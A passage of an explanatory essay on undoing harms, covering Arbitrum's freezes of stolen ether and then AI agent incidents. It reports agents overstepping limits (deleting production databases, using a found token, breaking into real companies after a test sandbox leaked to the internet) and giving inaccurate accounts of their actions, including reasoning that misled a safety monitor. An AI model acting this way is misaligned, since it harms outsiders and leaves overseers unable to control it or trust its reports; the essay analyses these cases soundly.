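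The attacker deposited most of the rsETH with Aave, a lending service that runs on smart contracts, and borrowed more than 82,000 ether against it. Aave's contracts worked as written, but the attack had left rsETH without full backing, so the people who had lent ether through Aave faced losses of roughly $200 million. The attacker kept 30,766 of the ether, worth about $71 million, at an address on Arbitrum.

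Arbitrum's own software had not failed, so the council, unlike Bitcoin's users in 2010, was not repairing the system itself. In this respect the action resembled Ethereum's 2016 fork, although Ethereum had no body with a reserved power to intervene. The theft fits poorly with the example of an emergency in Arbitrum's constitution.

### Moving ether without the key

Users send messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum through a smart contract on Ethereum called the inbox. If Ben sends an instruction to move 5 ether from his Arbitrum account, Ethereum checks his signature, and the inbox passes the instruction on with his address as the sender. Arbitrum's software relies on the inbox to identify the sender correctly.

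The council exploited this reliance. According to its notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), it replaced the inbox's code with a version that could name any address as the sender. It then sent an instruction in the name of the attacker's address to transfer the 30,766 ether to a new address, and restored the original code. All three steps took place in a single Ethereum transaction, so if any step had failed, none would have taken effect. Nobody else's balance changed, and the network kept running.

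Nobody has a key to the new address, so the ether can leave it only if somebody changes the inbox again. Because the inbox is core software, changing it requires a vote of the DAO unless the council declares another emergency. The council said it would leave the release to a vote. This was partly self-restraint, because nine members could technically have used the same method to send the ether anywhere.

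Sources give different dates for the council's action. The council's notice gives 11:26 p.m. New York time on April 21, whereas jemhs and The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) give April 20. The notice probably combines the New York time with the date in UTC, the international time standard, which was already April 21. Arbitrum's announcement on X, to which Travers Smith links, supports this, because the post's identification number encodes a posting time of 11:46 p.m. on April 20 in New York. The council therefore acted about two and a half days after the theft.

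One council member said that "countless hours of debates" had preceded the decision. Law enforcement had provided information about the attacker's identity. Within hours of the freeze, the attacker moved another 75,700 or so ether to two new addresses, according to jemhs. The council had frozen less than a third of the ether the attacker still held at the time, and had publicly shown that it could freeze ether on Arbitrum.

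### Objections on the forum

Most commenters on the council's notice approved of the rescue, and one wrote that everybody had known about the council's powers. But several worried about what the council might do next. Robby Greenfield, who called the action "the right call", pointed out that the method works on any address, whether or not a thief controls it. The council had restored the old code at once, but nine of its members could change it again.

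The council itself chose the narrow scope that another commenter praised. No rule confined the council to one address or prevented it from naming a recipient. Sui's validators, by contrast, voted for software that allowed only two specified transactions.

Others complained that the council had no published criteria on which thefts qualified, how certain it had to be, or whether the authorities had to request a freeze. The constitution's reference to security emergencies does not settle these questions, so, like the LME's rule, it only partly meets Fuller's objection. Travers Smith suspects that many users will have been surprised to learn of the power, because they think of a layer-2 network as infrastructure, like Ethereum itself.

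Greenfield also criticized the council's model for disclosing actions only afterward. But with advance notice, the attacker could have moved the ether in seconds. Greenfield acknowledged the value of speed. During the same crisis, Aave's token holders had been unable to change its lending limits quickly enough. A stronger criticism is that the council's notice explained how it had moved the ether but gave hardly any reasons or evidence. The notice did not mention law enforcement, and one commenter objected to that omission.

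jemhs thinks the action met with less anger than it might have because the target was an identified criminal, outside authorities supported the identification, nobody else's assets moved and the council announced the action promptly. Remove any of these conditions and the action becomes much harder to defend. Suppose investigators had traced the stolen ether to Cleo, who had innocently sold the attacker something. She would have lost it without a hearing, and to get it back she would have had to win a vote among strangers that takes about seven weeks. jemhs recommends that a council's charter provide for returning assets if an identification proves wrong.

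Commenters asked the council to publish an emergency policy. In May, a delegate (someone who votes on behalf of other token holders) was still calling for a standing policy on frozen assets. When Binance asked for its funds in November, it had to use the same one-off procedure as KelpDAO's victims.

### Forty-nine days and a promise to pay the lawyers

On April 25 Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional AIP*, asked the DAO to release the ether to a recovery effort for holders of rsETH. The proposal allowed a week for discussion, a week for a trial vote, three days before the binding vote and 14 days for the vote itself, followed by 18 days of waiting periods before the transfer. These safeguards are meant to protect users from sudden changes to the software, but they mainly prolonged the crisis for Aave's users, some of whom had open loans that became riskier with every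 day of delay.

The proposal did not specify which victims would be repaid first. Suppose Ana had lent 100 ether through Aave on Arbitrum and Ben had lent 100 through Aave on Ethereum. The attacker took all 200, and the council rescued 80. One delegate wanted Arbitrum's users to be repaid in full before anyone else, which would give Ana 80 and Ben nothing. He argued that only Arbitrum had been able to save anything, and that its DAO should not use its discretion to subsidise losses on other networks. A group of delegates preferred equal treatment, which would give Ana and Ben 40 each, because the ether had never belonged to Arbitrum's treasury.

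Equal treatment seems fairer, because where the attacker chose to leave the ether is a poor basis for deciding whose loss matters more. The question also became less pressing as companies and individuals pledged about 137,700 ether, worth nearly $327 million, to the recovery effort in addition to the frozen ether.

Aave Labs also promised to cover the legal costs and liabilities of the council's members, of the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, and of Offchain Labs, which develops its software. The promise had no upper limit and excluded only fraud and wilful misconduct. It did not directly protect the delegates who would vote on the release, and several of them objected to this.

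Most victims of theft could not make such a promise, though people who move $71 million of somebody else's ether understandably want one. If a council comes to expect one, a large company will recover its assets more easily than an individual who has lost their savings, even with the same evidence. Aave Labs made its promise after the freeze, so there is no sign that it influenced the council's decision to act.

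### The claims of North Korea's creditors

On May 1 the DAO faced a rival claim to the ether. Gerstein, a lawyer for people with unpaid US court judgments against North Korea, posted a restraining notice and three writs of execution (orders to hand over property to satisfy a judgment) in the forum thread about the release. A federal court in New York had authorised him to serve the papers on Arbitrum DAO.

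His clients included Han Kim and Yong Seok Kim, whose relative North Korea had killed. A US court awarded them more than $300 million in 2015. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, they relied on two US statutes, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which let victims collect from the assets of states that sponsor terrorism. They reasoned that if North Korea's hackers had taken the ether, it now belonged to North Korea.

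The creditors could do little while the ether was at the attacker's address, because an anonymous hacker ignores court orders and no judge can transfer ether without the key. By moving the ether, the council put it under the control of people whom a court could find and punish, so anybody with a claim against the thief could pursue it. The rescuers had expected to settle only how to divide it among the victims of the hack.

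The notice also raised the question of the DAO's legal status. ForkLog, another news outlet, reports that the court papers classed it as a general partnership, in which each partner can be personally liable for the partnership's debts. Someone who voted with only a few tokens might then worry about breaking a court order, or even about owing money.

Aave LLC, an affiliate of Aave Labs, asked the court on May 4 to lift the notice or require the creditors to post a bond of at least $300 million to cover possible damage. The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026) reports that the company argued that North Korea's involvement had not been proved and would make no difference even if it were. "A thief does not own what he steals", said Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov. He compared the council to a bystander who recovers a jeweller's stolen diamonds from the thief.

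The comparison is persuasive as a matter of fairness. The Kims suffered a terrible wrong, but Aave's lenders had nothing to do with it, and taking the ether would make them pay North Korea's debt. The diamonds may be an imperfect match in law, because the attacker borrowed the ether from Aave against collateral that lacked full backing, rather than taking it directly. A thief usually gets no title to stolen goods, but in many legal systems someone who tricks an owner into handing goods over gets title until the owner cancels the deal. The creditors could argue that North Korea owned the ether in this limited sense. Aave could answer that its users were entitled to cancel and that the creditors cannot acquire a better right than the hackers had.

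The DAO's trial vote went ahead despite the notice. By May 8 about 91% of the votes had supported releasing the ether, and most of the others were abstentions. That day Judge Margaret Garnett changed the notice to allow the binding vote and the transfer of the ether to a wallet belonging to Aave LLC. The Arbitrum Foundation assured delegates, quoting her order, that voting or taking part in the transfer "shall not be in violation of the Restraining Notice". But yyctrader explains in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* that Aave LLC had to agree to obey the notice too. The creditors' claim would still apply to the ether after the transfer, and Garnett reserved her decision on everything else.

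Under the amended proposal of May 11 from Aave Labs and colleagues, Aave LLC would hold the ether while the court deliberated. The original plan was to hold it in a wallet with keys held by four organisations, three of which would have to approve each payment. OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026) describes a further order from Garnett, dated May 13, which moved the hearing on Aave's motion to June and asked both sides for more written arguments. Neither of her May orders decided who owned the ether.

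Delegates compared the binding proposal's text with its transaction, a check Sui's validators had no chance to make. In the *Constitutional AIP* thread, one delegate noticed that the transaction would transfer 0.05 ether (roughly $100) less than the text stated. The difference turned out to be for the transaction fee.

The governance team of L2BEAT, a group that assesses layer-2 networks, voted for the transfer and denied that a court had forced the DAO's decision. Garnett had indeed not ordered anyone to vote yes, but the DAO could not lawfully release the ether until she changed the notice. After that, Arbitrum's token holders could only leave the ether where it was or authorise its transfer to the one recipient she had approved.

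### When a court gives the order

In April the council acted before a court became involved, but after an earlier theft an English court gave the order before anyone moved the assets. Thieves took about $320 million from the Wormhole bridge in February 2022 and later deposited some of it in Oasis, an application for managing assets held in smart contracts. Tai Mo Shan, an affiliate of the trading firm Jump Crypto, asked the High Court for help. In *Tai Mo Shan v Oazo* (2023) the court ordered Oazo, the company behind Oasis, to use a known weakness in the software to take the assets out without the thieves' key.

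Travers Smith understands that Oazo had not intended to have this ability. Oasis's users, unlike Arbitrum's, therefore had no published rule to warn them. But the decision came from a judge with no stake in the result, which the council could not offer. An owner wrongly deprived of assets could also have gone back to the court, under rules that long predated the theft.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on finding someone who can be ordered to act. In this case there was Oazo, a company in the judge's jurisdiction that controlled the relevant contract. The case also gives software companies a reason to remove their ability to move users' assets, or at least not to advertise it, because a court cannot order a company to move assets it has no power over.

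Another English case concerned whether developers might have a duty to help owners even if they didn't want to. Tulip Trading, a company that said it could no longer access its bitcoins, sued several Bitcoin developers. It argued that they controlled the network's software and so had to act for owners whose coins were stolen or inaccessible, for instance by changing the code. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held that the argument was serious enough for a trial. It did not decide whether the duty existed, and the question never went to trial.

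According to Travers Smith, which acted in the case, the answer depends on how much control the developers have. Bitcoin's developers can write new software but cannot make anyone install it. If a court made them liable for refusing to help, volunteers might stop contributing. Developers could also face contradictory duties if two people claimed the same coins.

Arbitrum's council has far more control. Its twelve members are publicly known, and any nine of them can move any ether on the network within minutes. jemhs thinks a court would probably treat them as fiduciaries, people who must put the interests of those they serve ahead of their own, though no court had yet ruled on this. If so, it is unclear whom they serve. A duty to ARB holders might favour protecting the network's reputation for neutrality, while a duty to users might favour rescuing every theft victim. After the KelpDAO action,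 a user who loses a few thousand dollars can ask why the council will not help them too. The council could at least answer such users if it had a policy that set a minimum amount and a standard of proof.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance's hot wallets, whose keys the company kept online to pay out withdrawals quickly. The transfers carried valid signatures, so the blockchains accepted them. This time the theft involved no forged message or faulty contract, and any intervention would have to override transactions that were valid under each network's rules.

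Several companies intervened anyway. *Masks Off* (Torpey, 2026) gives the amounts below. The figure for Ripple comes from Binance's co-founder Yi He.

| Who acted | What they blocked or moved | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | Its dollar token, USDT | $1.567 billion |
| Circle | Its dollar token, USDC | $800 million |
| Ripple | Various assets | $200 million |
| World Liberty Financial | Its dollar token, USD1 | Tens of millions of dollars |
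| Arbitrum's Security Council | Ether and ARB on Arbitrum | $30 million |

Binance put the total at roughly $3 billion. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports an estimate by the analysis firm Elliptic that about 44% of $6.43 billion, or $2.8 billion, had been frozen.

Circle acted within about an hour after the stolen funds first moved. Tether's chief executive announced its freeze on X at about 5:25 p.m. New York time, judging by the post's ID number. The council followed at 8:08 p.m., using the same method as in April. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese report, dates the council's action to the morning of October 30 in Hong Kong.

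The council moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, the token used to vote in the DAO. The DAO's most demanding type of proposal can pass with as few as 150 million ARB in favour, so a thief who had kept these tokens could have cast about half that minimum. Unlike the theft from KelpDAO, this one could therefore have affected Arbitrum's own governance, which brings it somewhat closer to the security emergencies that the constitution provides for.

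### How stablecoin issuers freeze tokens

USDT and USDC are stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, in this case one dollar. The issuer controls the token's smart contract, which includes a list of blocked addresses. Once the issuer adds an address to the list, the contract blocks transfers of any tokens held there. The issuer can do this without the agreement of the network's validators. It also holds the dollars behind the tokens, so it can refuse to redeem the tokens.

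This makes a stablecoin issuer much like a bank, as critics said after the theft. Torpey quotes the journalist Izabella Kaminska, who saw nothing wrong with freezing but thought it contradicted cryptocurrency's original promise that nobody could confiscate your money. That is a fair criticism of the industry's advertising but a weaker argument against the freezes, since anyone who buys a token backed by a company's dollars already depends on that company.

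A more serious problem is that the issuers do not seem to follow a consistent rule. Earlier in 2026, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, had said the company would not freeze USDC without a court order or a direction from law enforcement. Critics had accused it of doing too little after other thefts. Amanda Fischer, a former chief of staff at the SEC, complained that issuers sometimes claim to need a court order and sometimes do not. Unless an authority had contacted Circle within that hour, the company announced one rule and applied another, as Quoine had. The victims of the earlier thefts have more reason to object to this inconsistency than the Binance thieves do.

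A fast freeze is more effective and fairer to third parties. Suppose the thief uses 1,000 stolen USDC to buy ether from Ben. If Circle has already blocked the thief's address, the trade fails and Ben keeps his ether. If Circle acts a day later and blocks Ben's address, Ben has lost his ether and can't use the USDC he received. An issuer that waits for a judge may have to choose between leaving the money unfrozen and harming someone who relied on it. An issuer that acts immediately avoids this choice but has to take the victim's word that there was a theft.

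A sensible compromise is to freeze funds quickly for a short, fixed period and require a court order to extend the freeze. Something like this happened with part of Binance's funds, though without a published deadline. EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026) reported on November 14 that a US court had authorised the seizure or restraint of more than $1.2 billion of the stolen assets. Investigators were pursuing forfeiture, which would give the government ownership. As with the KelpDAO ether, the freeze had allowed parties other than the company that lost the assets to claim them.

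### What nobody could freeze

More than half of the stolen assets escaped. No single party can block a bitcoin address, because Bitcoin has no issuer or council, and miners worldwide would have to agree to ignore the thieves' transactions. 蕃新聞 links to a report that the thieves had moved about 80% of the stolen SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and exchanged it for bitcoin through THORChain to avoid a freeze.

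No company runs THORChain, but its operators can halt trading. They had already argued over whether to do so in 2025, when thieves used the network after robbing the exchange Bybit. Three operators stopped trading in ether, and others soon restarted it. Supporters of a halt could say that the operators were earning fees from laundering stolen money and could stop it. Opponents could reply that a halt blocks every honest user too, and that a network that stops for one theft will get requests to stop for others. A halt is also useful only while the thieves still have something to exchange, because it would not bring back assets already converted to bitcoin.

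Varghese, in *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court*, reports that Binance obtained an order from the courts of Abu Dhabi's financial centre covering slightly more than the amount stolen. Such an order does not affect the Bitcoin network, whose software cannot read it. It is addressed to people, who risk punishment for disobeying it if the court can reach them. According to Thompson (2026), in *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement*, Binance has been sending notices to wallets through bitcoin transactions.

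The thieves are unlikely to give up the coins because of a notice, but others may have to take it into account. The notice stays on the public ledger, where an exchange or broker can find it before accepting coins from that address. Anyone who buys the coins anyway will struggle to claim later that they did so innocently. The SEC's reasoning about absurd prices is similar, but it works less well here because a buyer sees a strange price immediately, while a warning attached to a coin's history has to be searched for.

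### The vote on Binance's funds

On November 5 Binance asked Arbitrum DAO for the ether and ARB that the council had moved. Binance had already covered its customers' losses with its own money and an insurance fund, and the returned assets would help replace that money. The proposal copied much of the KelpDAO procedure, including the temporary change to the inbox. Three Binance companies promised to cover the legal costs of the council and the organisations behind Arbitrum, again without an upper limit.

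Binance also seems to have learned from the dispute with North Korea's creditors. In its proposal, it says that the assets can be traced to its wallets and that the process will pause if a court forbids the transfer. This gives rival claimants a chance to come forward, but it also means a judge could block the return even after token holders approve it. The analysis firm TRM Labs has attributed this theft to North Korea too, so the same creditors could make the same argument about these assets.

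The case for returning the assets is simpler than it was in May, because there is one victim, Binance, and it has already paid its customers. Binance failed to protect its keys, but the moral hazard argument for leaving Knight Capital with its losses is weak here because no innocent trader would lose anything by the return. Binance would also still lose whatever the freezes missed, which gives it a strong reason to take more care in future.

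CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the proposal had 160.6 million ARB in its favour on December 2, above the threshold of 150 million. That is about 1.6% of the 10 billion ARB that Arbitrum first created, a smaller share than took part in Ethereum's coin vote of 2016. The comparison is a little unfair, because the DAO's treasury holds many of the tokens and does not vote, and because this vote lasted two weeks instead of a few hours. Still, it is hard to describe the result as the will of Arbitrum's users, many of whom own no ARB.

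Voting was due to close on December 4, and any transfer had to wait at least another 18 days. The assets could therefore not reach Binance before about December 22, nearly eight weeks after the council took a few hours to secure them. The price of ether fell from about $2,249 on November 5 to less than $1,600 in early December, cutting the value of the 8,426 ether by more than $5 million. Binance will bear that loss if it gets the ether back, since it has already repaid its customers. The council could have avoided the loss by selling the ether for dollars in October, but then nine people would have been making investment decisions for someone else as well as holding the assets.

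## When AI agents caused harm: what was undone and by whom

AI agents have deleted companies' databases, given a stranger digital tokens worth a fortune and broken into the systems of real businesses. Almost nobody argued that these outcomes should stand, whereas the hedge fund Elliott argued for upholding its nickel trades. The difficulty was usually in noticing the damage, finding out whether it could still be repaired and getting the cooperation of whoever could repair it.

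### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. During a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software, the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data.

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of his database and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. He tried a rollback anyway and wrote, in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that "the rollback did work". The agent had also contradicted Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, which stated that a rollback includes "any database changes".

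Lemkin could reverse the deletion himself, without anyone's permission. Rolling back a Replit project also removes whatever the user has done since the chosen point, including edits and conversations with the agent. A rollback of the Flow blockchain would have erased strangers' payments in the same way, but here the person who wanted the rollback bore the loss.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. He also said Replit had backups, so the company could probably have helped if Lemkin had believed the agent. Replit then began separating development databases from those with live data and added a mode in which the agent can only plan, Fortune (2025) reported.

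### PocketOS and a missing backup

A similar deletion did more harm in 2026 because the user could not reach the surviving copy. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On April 24, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the software when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, but the volume held the production database.

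The founder, Jer Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. He had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to destroy the backups too.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later it still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, although the payment system was still charging them.

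On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back. According to Good Morning America (2026), he and Railway's chief executive both said publicly that the recovery took only 30 minutes once they were in touch. Railway had kept disaster backups at another site. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab adds in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. Most of the disruption therefore came from the two days it took to connect Crane with someone who could restore the data.

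Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that someone had deleted through its website, but it applied no delay when a program sent the same instruction directly. It has since extended the delay to programs, which makes sense because an agent is at least as likely as a person to delete the wrong thing.

The recovery did not undo Saturday's disruption to PocketOS, the rental companies and the people waiting for cars. The rental companies and their customers had no part in choosing the agent or the host. According to PC Gamer, Crane consulted lawyers but also admitted that PocketOS should not have kept a key to its live systems on its computer. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, whereas Railway's Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that Railway had made it too easy to create the broadest kind. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's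 entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

PocketOS was lucky that Railway had a copy that the agent could not reach. In another case, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season weeks before its release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the show could not air and months of work were lost.

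### A tip that was a thousand times too large

Backups can't recover something an agent has given away. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). Strangers created a joke cryptocurrency named after the bot and gave the bot 5% of the supply. SolanaFloor reports that the bot began regularly sending small amounts to people who asked for help, usually with an insult.

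On February 22 a user of the social network X asked the bot for 4 SOL, Solana's currency, then worth roughly $300, saying his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the bot sent about 52,439,000 of its tokens, its entire holding, instead of the intended 52,439. The tokens were worth about $250,000 by the bot's account, and more than $400,000 by other estimates.

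The recipient sold the tokens, but there were so few buyers that he reportedly made only about $40,000. The bot soon posted about its mistake, but it had signed the transfer with a valid key, so the network processed the transfer like any other. Only the recipient could have sent the tokens back, and once he had sold them he would have had to buy them again.

There is no public sign that Pash asked for their return. He might have had a claim, since many legal systems let someone who pays too much by mistake recover the excess. The recipient, who had asked for $300 and received $250,000, also had good reason to suspect an error. Quoine, the case on mistaken contracts, would not have settled the matter, because the bot had made a gift, not a trade.

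The claim would still have had problems. Pash had let the bot give tokens away, and it chose to give some to this person, so only the amount was wrong. According to ForkLog, the bot then called the episode "the funniest situation of my life". The recipient could argue that this sounded more like acceptance than a request for repayment. The strangers who had supplied the tokens had given them voluntarily, so they probably had no claim.

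A court would also have had to decide how much the recipient owed. If he had to repay $250,000 after selling the tokens for $40,000, he would end up $210,000 poorer because of a bot's mistake. If he kept the intended $300 and handed over the other $39,700, he would lose only his windfall. The second result seems much fairer, especially since Pash could not have sold the tokens for $250,000 either. The people who bought the tokens from the recipient at the market price should be able to keep them, as Cleo should keep the share she bought from Ben.

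*AI bot’s tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* reports that some people suspected a publicity stunt because the token's price rose 32% afterwards. This is only speculation, but it makes the incident poor evidence of how a serious dispute over an agent's payment would end.

Ordinary investors can now make similar mistakes with their savings. Finder examined the terms of five companies that let customers trade through AI agents, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all five put the risk of the agent's investment decisions on the customer. The US scheme that protects brokerage accounts covers up to $500,000 of assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not trades that an agent made against the customer's wishes. Robinhood requires a separate account for the agent, which limits the loss to the money in that account.

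### Claude's break-ins during safety tests

Unlike Lemkin, Crane and Pash, the companies that Anthropic's Claude models broke into in 2026 had not chosen to use an agent. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills and had told them to attack fictional companies in a simulation that was supposed to have no internet access. A misconfiguration at the firm that built the tests let the models reach the internet.

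On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins that the company had found by July 24. Anthropic began notifying the victims on July 27. None of them is known to have raised the alarm, and the two it had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

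The first search missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic says that by September it had notified everyone affected and searched about 481 million transcripts without finding further cases of similar severity. The victim of the January break-in did not know for about seven months that it had anything to repair. By contrast, a firm that makes a bad trade on a US stock exchange sees it at once and has 30 minutes to complain.

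The table sets out what the models did and how far anyone could undo it.

| What the model did | What somebody could undo | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | The public repository removed it within about an hour | 15 outside systems had already run it |
| The same model used a security company's leaked login details to enter its database | The company could replace the login details | The model had already had access to the data |
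| Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data and deleted a user's account | The company could restore the account if it had a backup | The model had obtained users' email addresses and private chats |
| An internal research model copied another organisation's files and installed a program for controlling its computer | The organisation could remove the program | The files had left its control |
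| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 changed a computer's settings and read someone's personal information | The owner could reset the settings | The information was no longer private |

The repository was PyPI, from which most users of the programming language Python install software. Its automated security systems removed the package weeks before Anthropic knew about it. PyPI needed nobody's permission because, like an exchange with a cancellation rule, it controls what it publishes, and its users know it removes harmful packages. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages to inspect them.

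A popular package could have done far more damage in the same hour. PyPI (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models. PyPI blocked the malicious version 2 hours and 32 minutes after its release. LiteLLM typically gets about 1,700 installations a minute, and 40% to 50% of them automatically fetch the newest version. At that rate, 100,000 to 130,000 installations could have fetched the malicious version before the block. Blocking it did not remove it from computers that had already installed it.

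In a related attack on another package, reports from people PyPI trusts automatically triggered a quarantine. The quarantine works like a freeze, in that PyPI can lift it if the reports are wrong, and the package's users will have lost little more than time.

Anthropic had much less power to repair the damage than PyPI did. It could not restore the deleted account or reset the changed settings without the owners' permission, and sending a model back to do it secretly would have been another break-in. But it could tell the victims what had happened, so that they could change passwords, check their systems and warn their own users. Prompt notification is the closest an agent's operator can come to reversing this kind of harm.

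Deleting the stolen data is complicated because the transcripts may contain some of it. Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, need those transcripts to investigate the break-ins. Destroying them immediately would have protected the victims' privacy a little but removed the evidence of what the models took.

In its July account, Anthropic said it was working with the victims to repair the damage, but it did not mention compensation. The victims had to at least spend time dealing with an accident in someone else's test. The people whose email addresses and chats the model downloaded depended on the victim company to tell them.

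### What an operator can undo

Who can undo a deletion depends less on who owns the data than on who controls the last good copy. Suppose Ana's agent deletes her firm's customer list. If she has a backup, she can restore the list herself, as Lemkin did. If only her hosting company has one, she depends on its staff, as Crane did. But if the agent emailed the list to Ben before deleting it, Ben will still have it after she restores her copy.

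This makes disclosure harder to reverse than theft. The thief lost the stolen ether when Arbitrum's council moved it, but Ben can return Ana's list and still have it, and nobody can easily prove that he has deleted every copy. Ana can make a stolen password useless within a minute by changing it, but she can't change her customers' addresses or medical histories. An operator should therefore worry more about an agent that can read sensitive records and send messages than about one that can only delete files with good backups.

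A backup works whether or not the user authorised the action. If Lemkin had told the agent to delete his database and then regretted it, the same rollback would have restored it, but Replit would have had little reason to refund him. Authorisation mainly affects who should bear the loss and whether the other party has to give anything back.

Suppose Ana tells her agent to send Ben $300 and it sends $300,000. Ben could probably have recognised the error. If Ana had asked it to send $300,000 and later changed her mind, Ben could reasonably keep the money. Support staff at the broker Robinhood can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, which would help to distinguish these cases. However, the company's terms leave the customer with the loss in both.

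Many instructions are too vague for such a clear answer. If Ana asks her agent to free up storage space and it deletes her old backups, she authorised some deletion, but perhaps not of the backups. Crane's case was clearer because he had asked for no deletion. Abdelwahab points out that an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can drift from what the user meant. The more actions an instruction might cover, the harder it is to call one of them a mistake afterwards.

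The user's authorisation hardly matters when an agent harms an outsider. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. Even if Anthropic had expressly told it to attack the company, the company would not have agreed to anything. Elliott, by contrast, had accepted the London Metal Exchange's rules before the exchange cancelled its trades.

### The agent's own account

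After an accident, people naturally ask the agent whether they can undo it. The Replit agent's answer was too pessimistic, and the software engineer Jack Vanlightly notes that Lemkin got his data back only because he ignored that answer. Someone more trusting might have spent weeks rebuilding a database that was still available.

Agents can also be too optimistic. When Crane asked the Cursor agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version. It then described deleting a volume as the most "irreversible action possible", which was also wrong, since Railway recovered the data. Anthropic's internal research model described taking over somebody else's cloud resources as "harmless and reversible" and treated that as a reason to go ahead. Because agents make errors in both directions, users cannot correct for them by always assuming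 the worst or the best.

One cause is that an agent often lacks the relevant facts. The PocketOS agent had no obvious way to find the copies at another site, and even the customer's screen wrongly showed the backups as unavailable. A careful human in its position might have made the same mistake. The Replit agent's mistake was easier to avoid, because the correct answer was in the documentation.

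An agent can also misread the evidence it has. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could tell that it was on the real internet. Other copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence separately, judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the break-in, the model's written reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Once it had committed to a plan, it tended to interpret what it saw in ways that let it continue. An agent working to finish a task may judge reversibility with the same bias, because believing that an action can be undone gives it a convenient reason to proceed.

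The answers also depend on how the question is put, so an investigator needs to know what to ask. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions, but 27% when told that its answer was a private note. In one exchange, Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that it was authorised at 95%. When asked who exactly had authorised it, the model conceded that nobody had permitted it to attack a real company's systems and that it had probably deleted a real user's account.

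Other people and programs may then repeat an agent's mistake. California Insider reported that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, although he had already done so. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's staff made a similar error in July, when they largely accepted the models' explanation that the models had thought they were in a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In September the staff wrote that they should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

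An agent's report is still useful as a list of things to check, such as which files it changed and which accounts it used. But to learn whether the damage is reversible, people should look at records the agent could not alter, ask whoever controls the backups, and try restoring a copy. Crane would have suffered much less if he had asked about the backups and tried restoring one before the agent had access to anything important.

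## Technical and legal means of undoing an AI agent's actions

A backup can restore a database that an AI agent deleted, but it cannot undo the agent's other actions, such as booking a hotel, paying for it and telling somebody about it before anyone notices a mistake. Engineers can make such a task easier to undo by saving a snapshot, preparing actions that offset earlier ones, or delaying each action before it takes effect. When these techniques fail, the user depends on whoever controls the other end of the transaction, or on the law.

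### One task, three techniques

Suppose Ana is organising a weekend away for her running club, and her agent picks the wrong weekend. It changes the date in the club's shared database, books ten rooms at Ben's hotel, pays Ben $2,000 with her card and emails Cleo, a coach who will lead a session. By the time Ana notices two hours later, another member has added five sign-ups to the database and Cleo has bought a train ticket.

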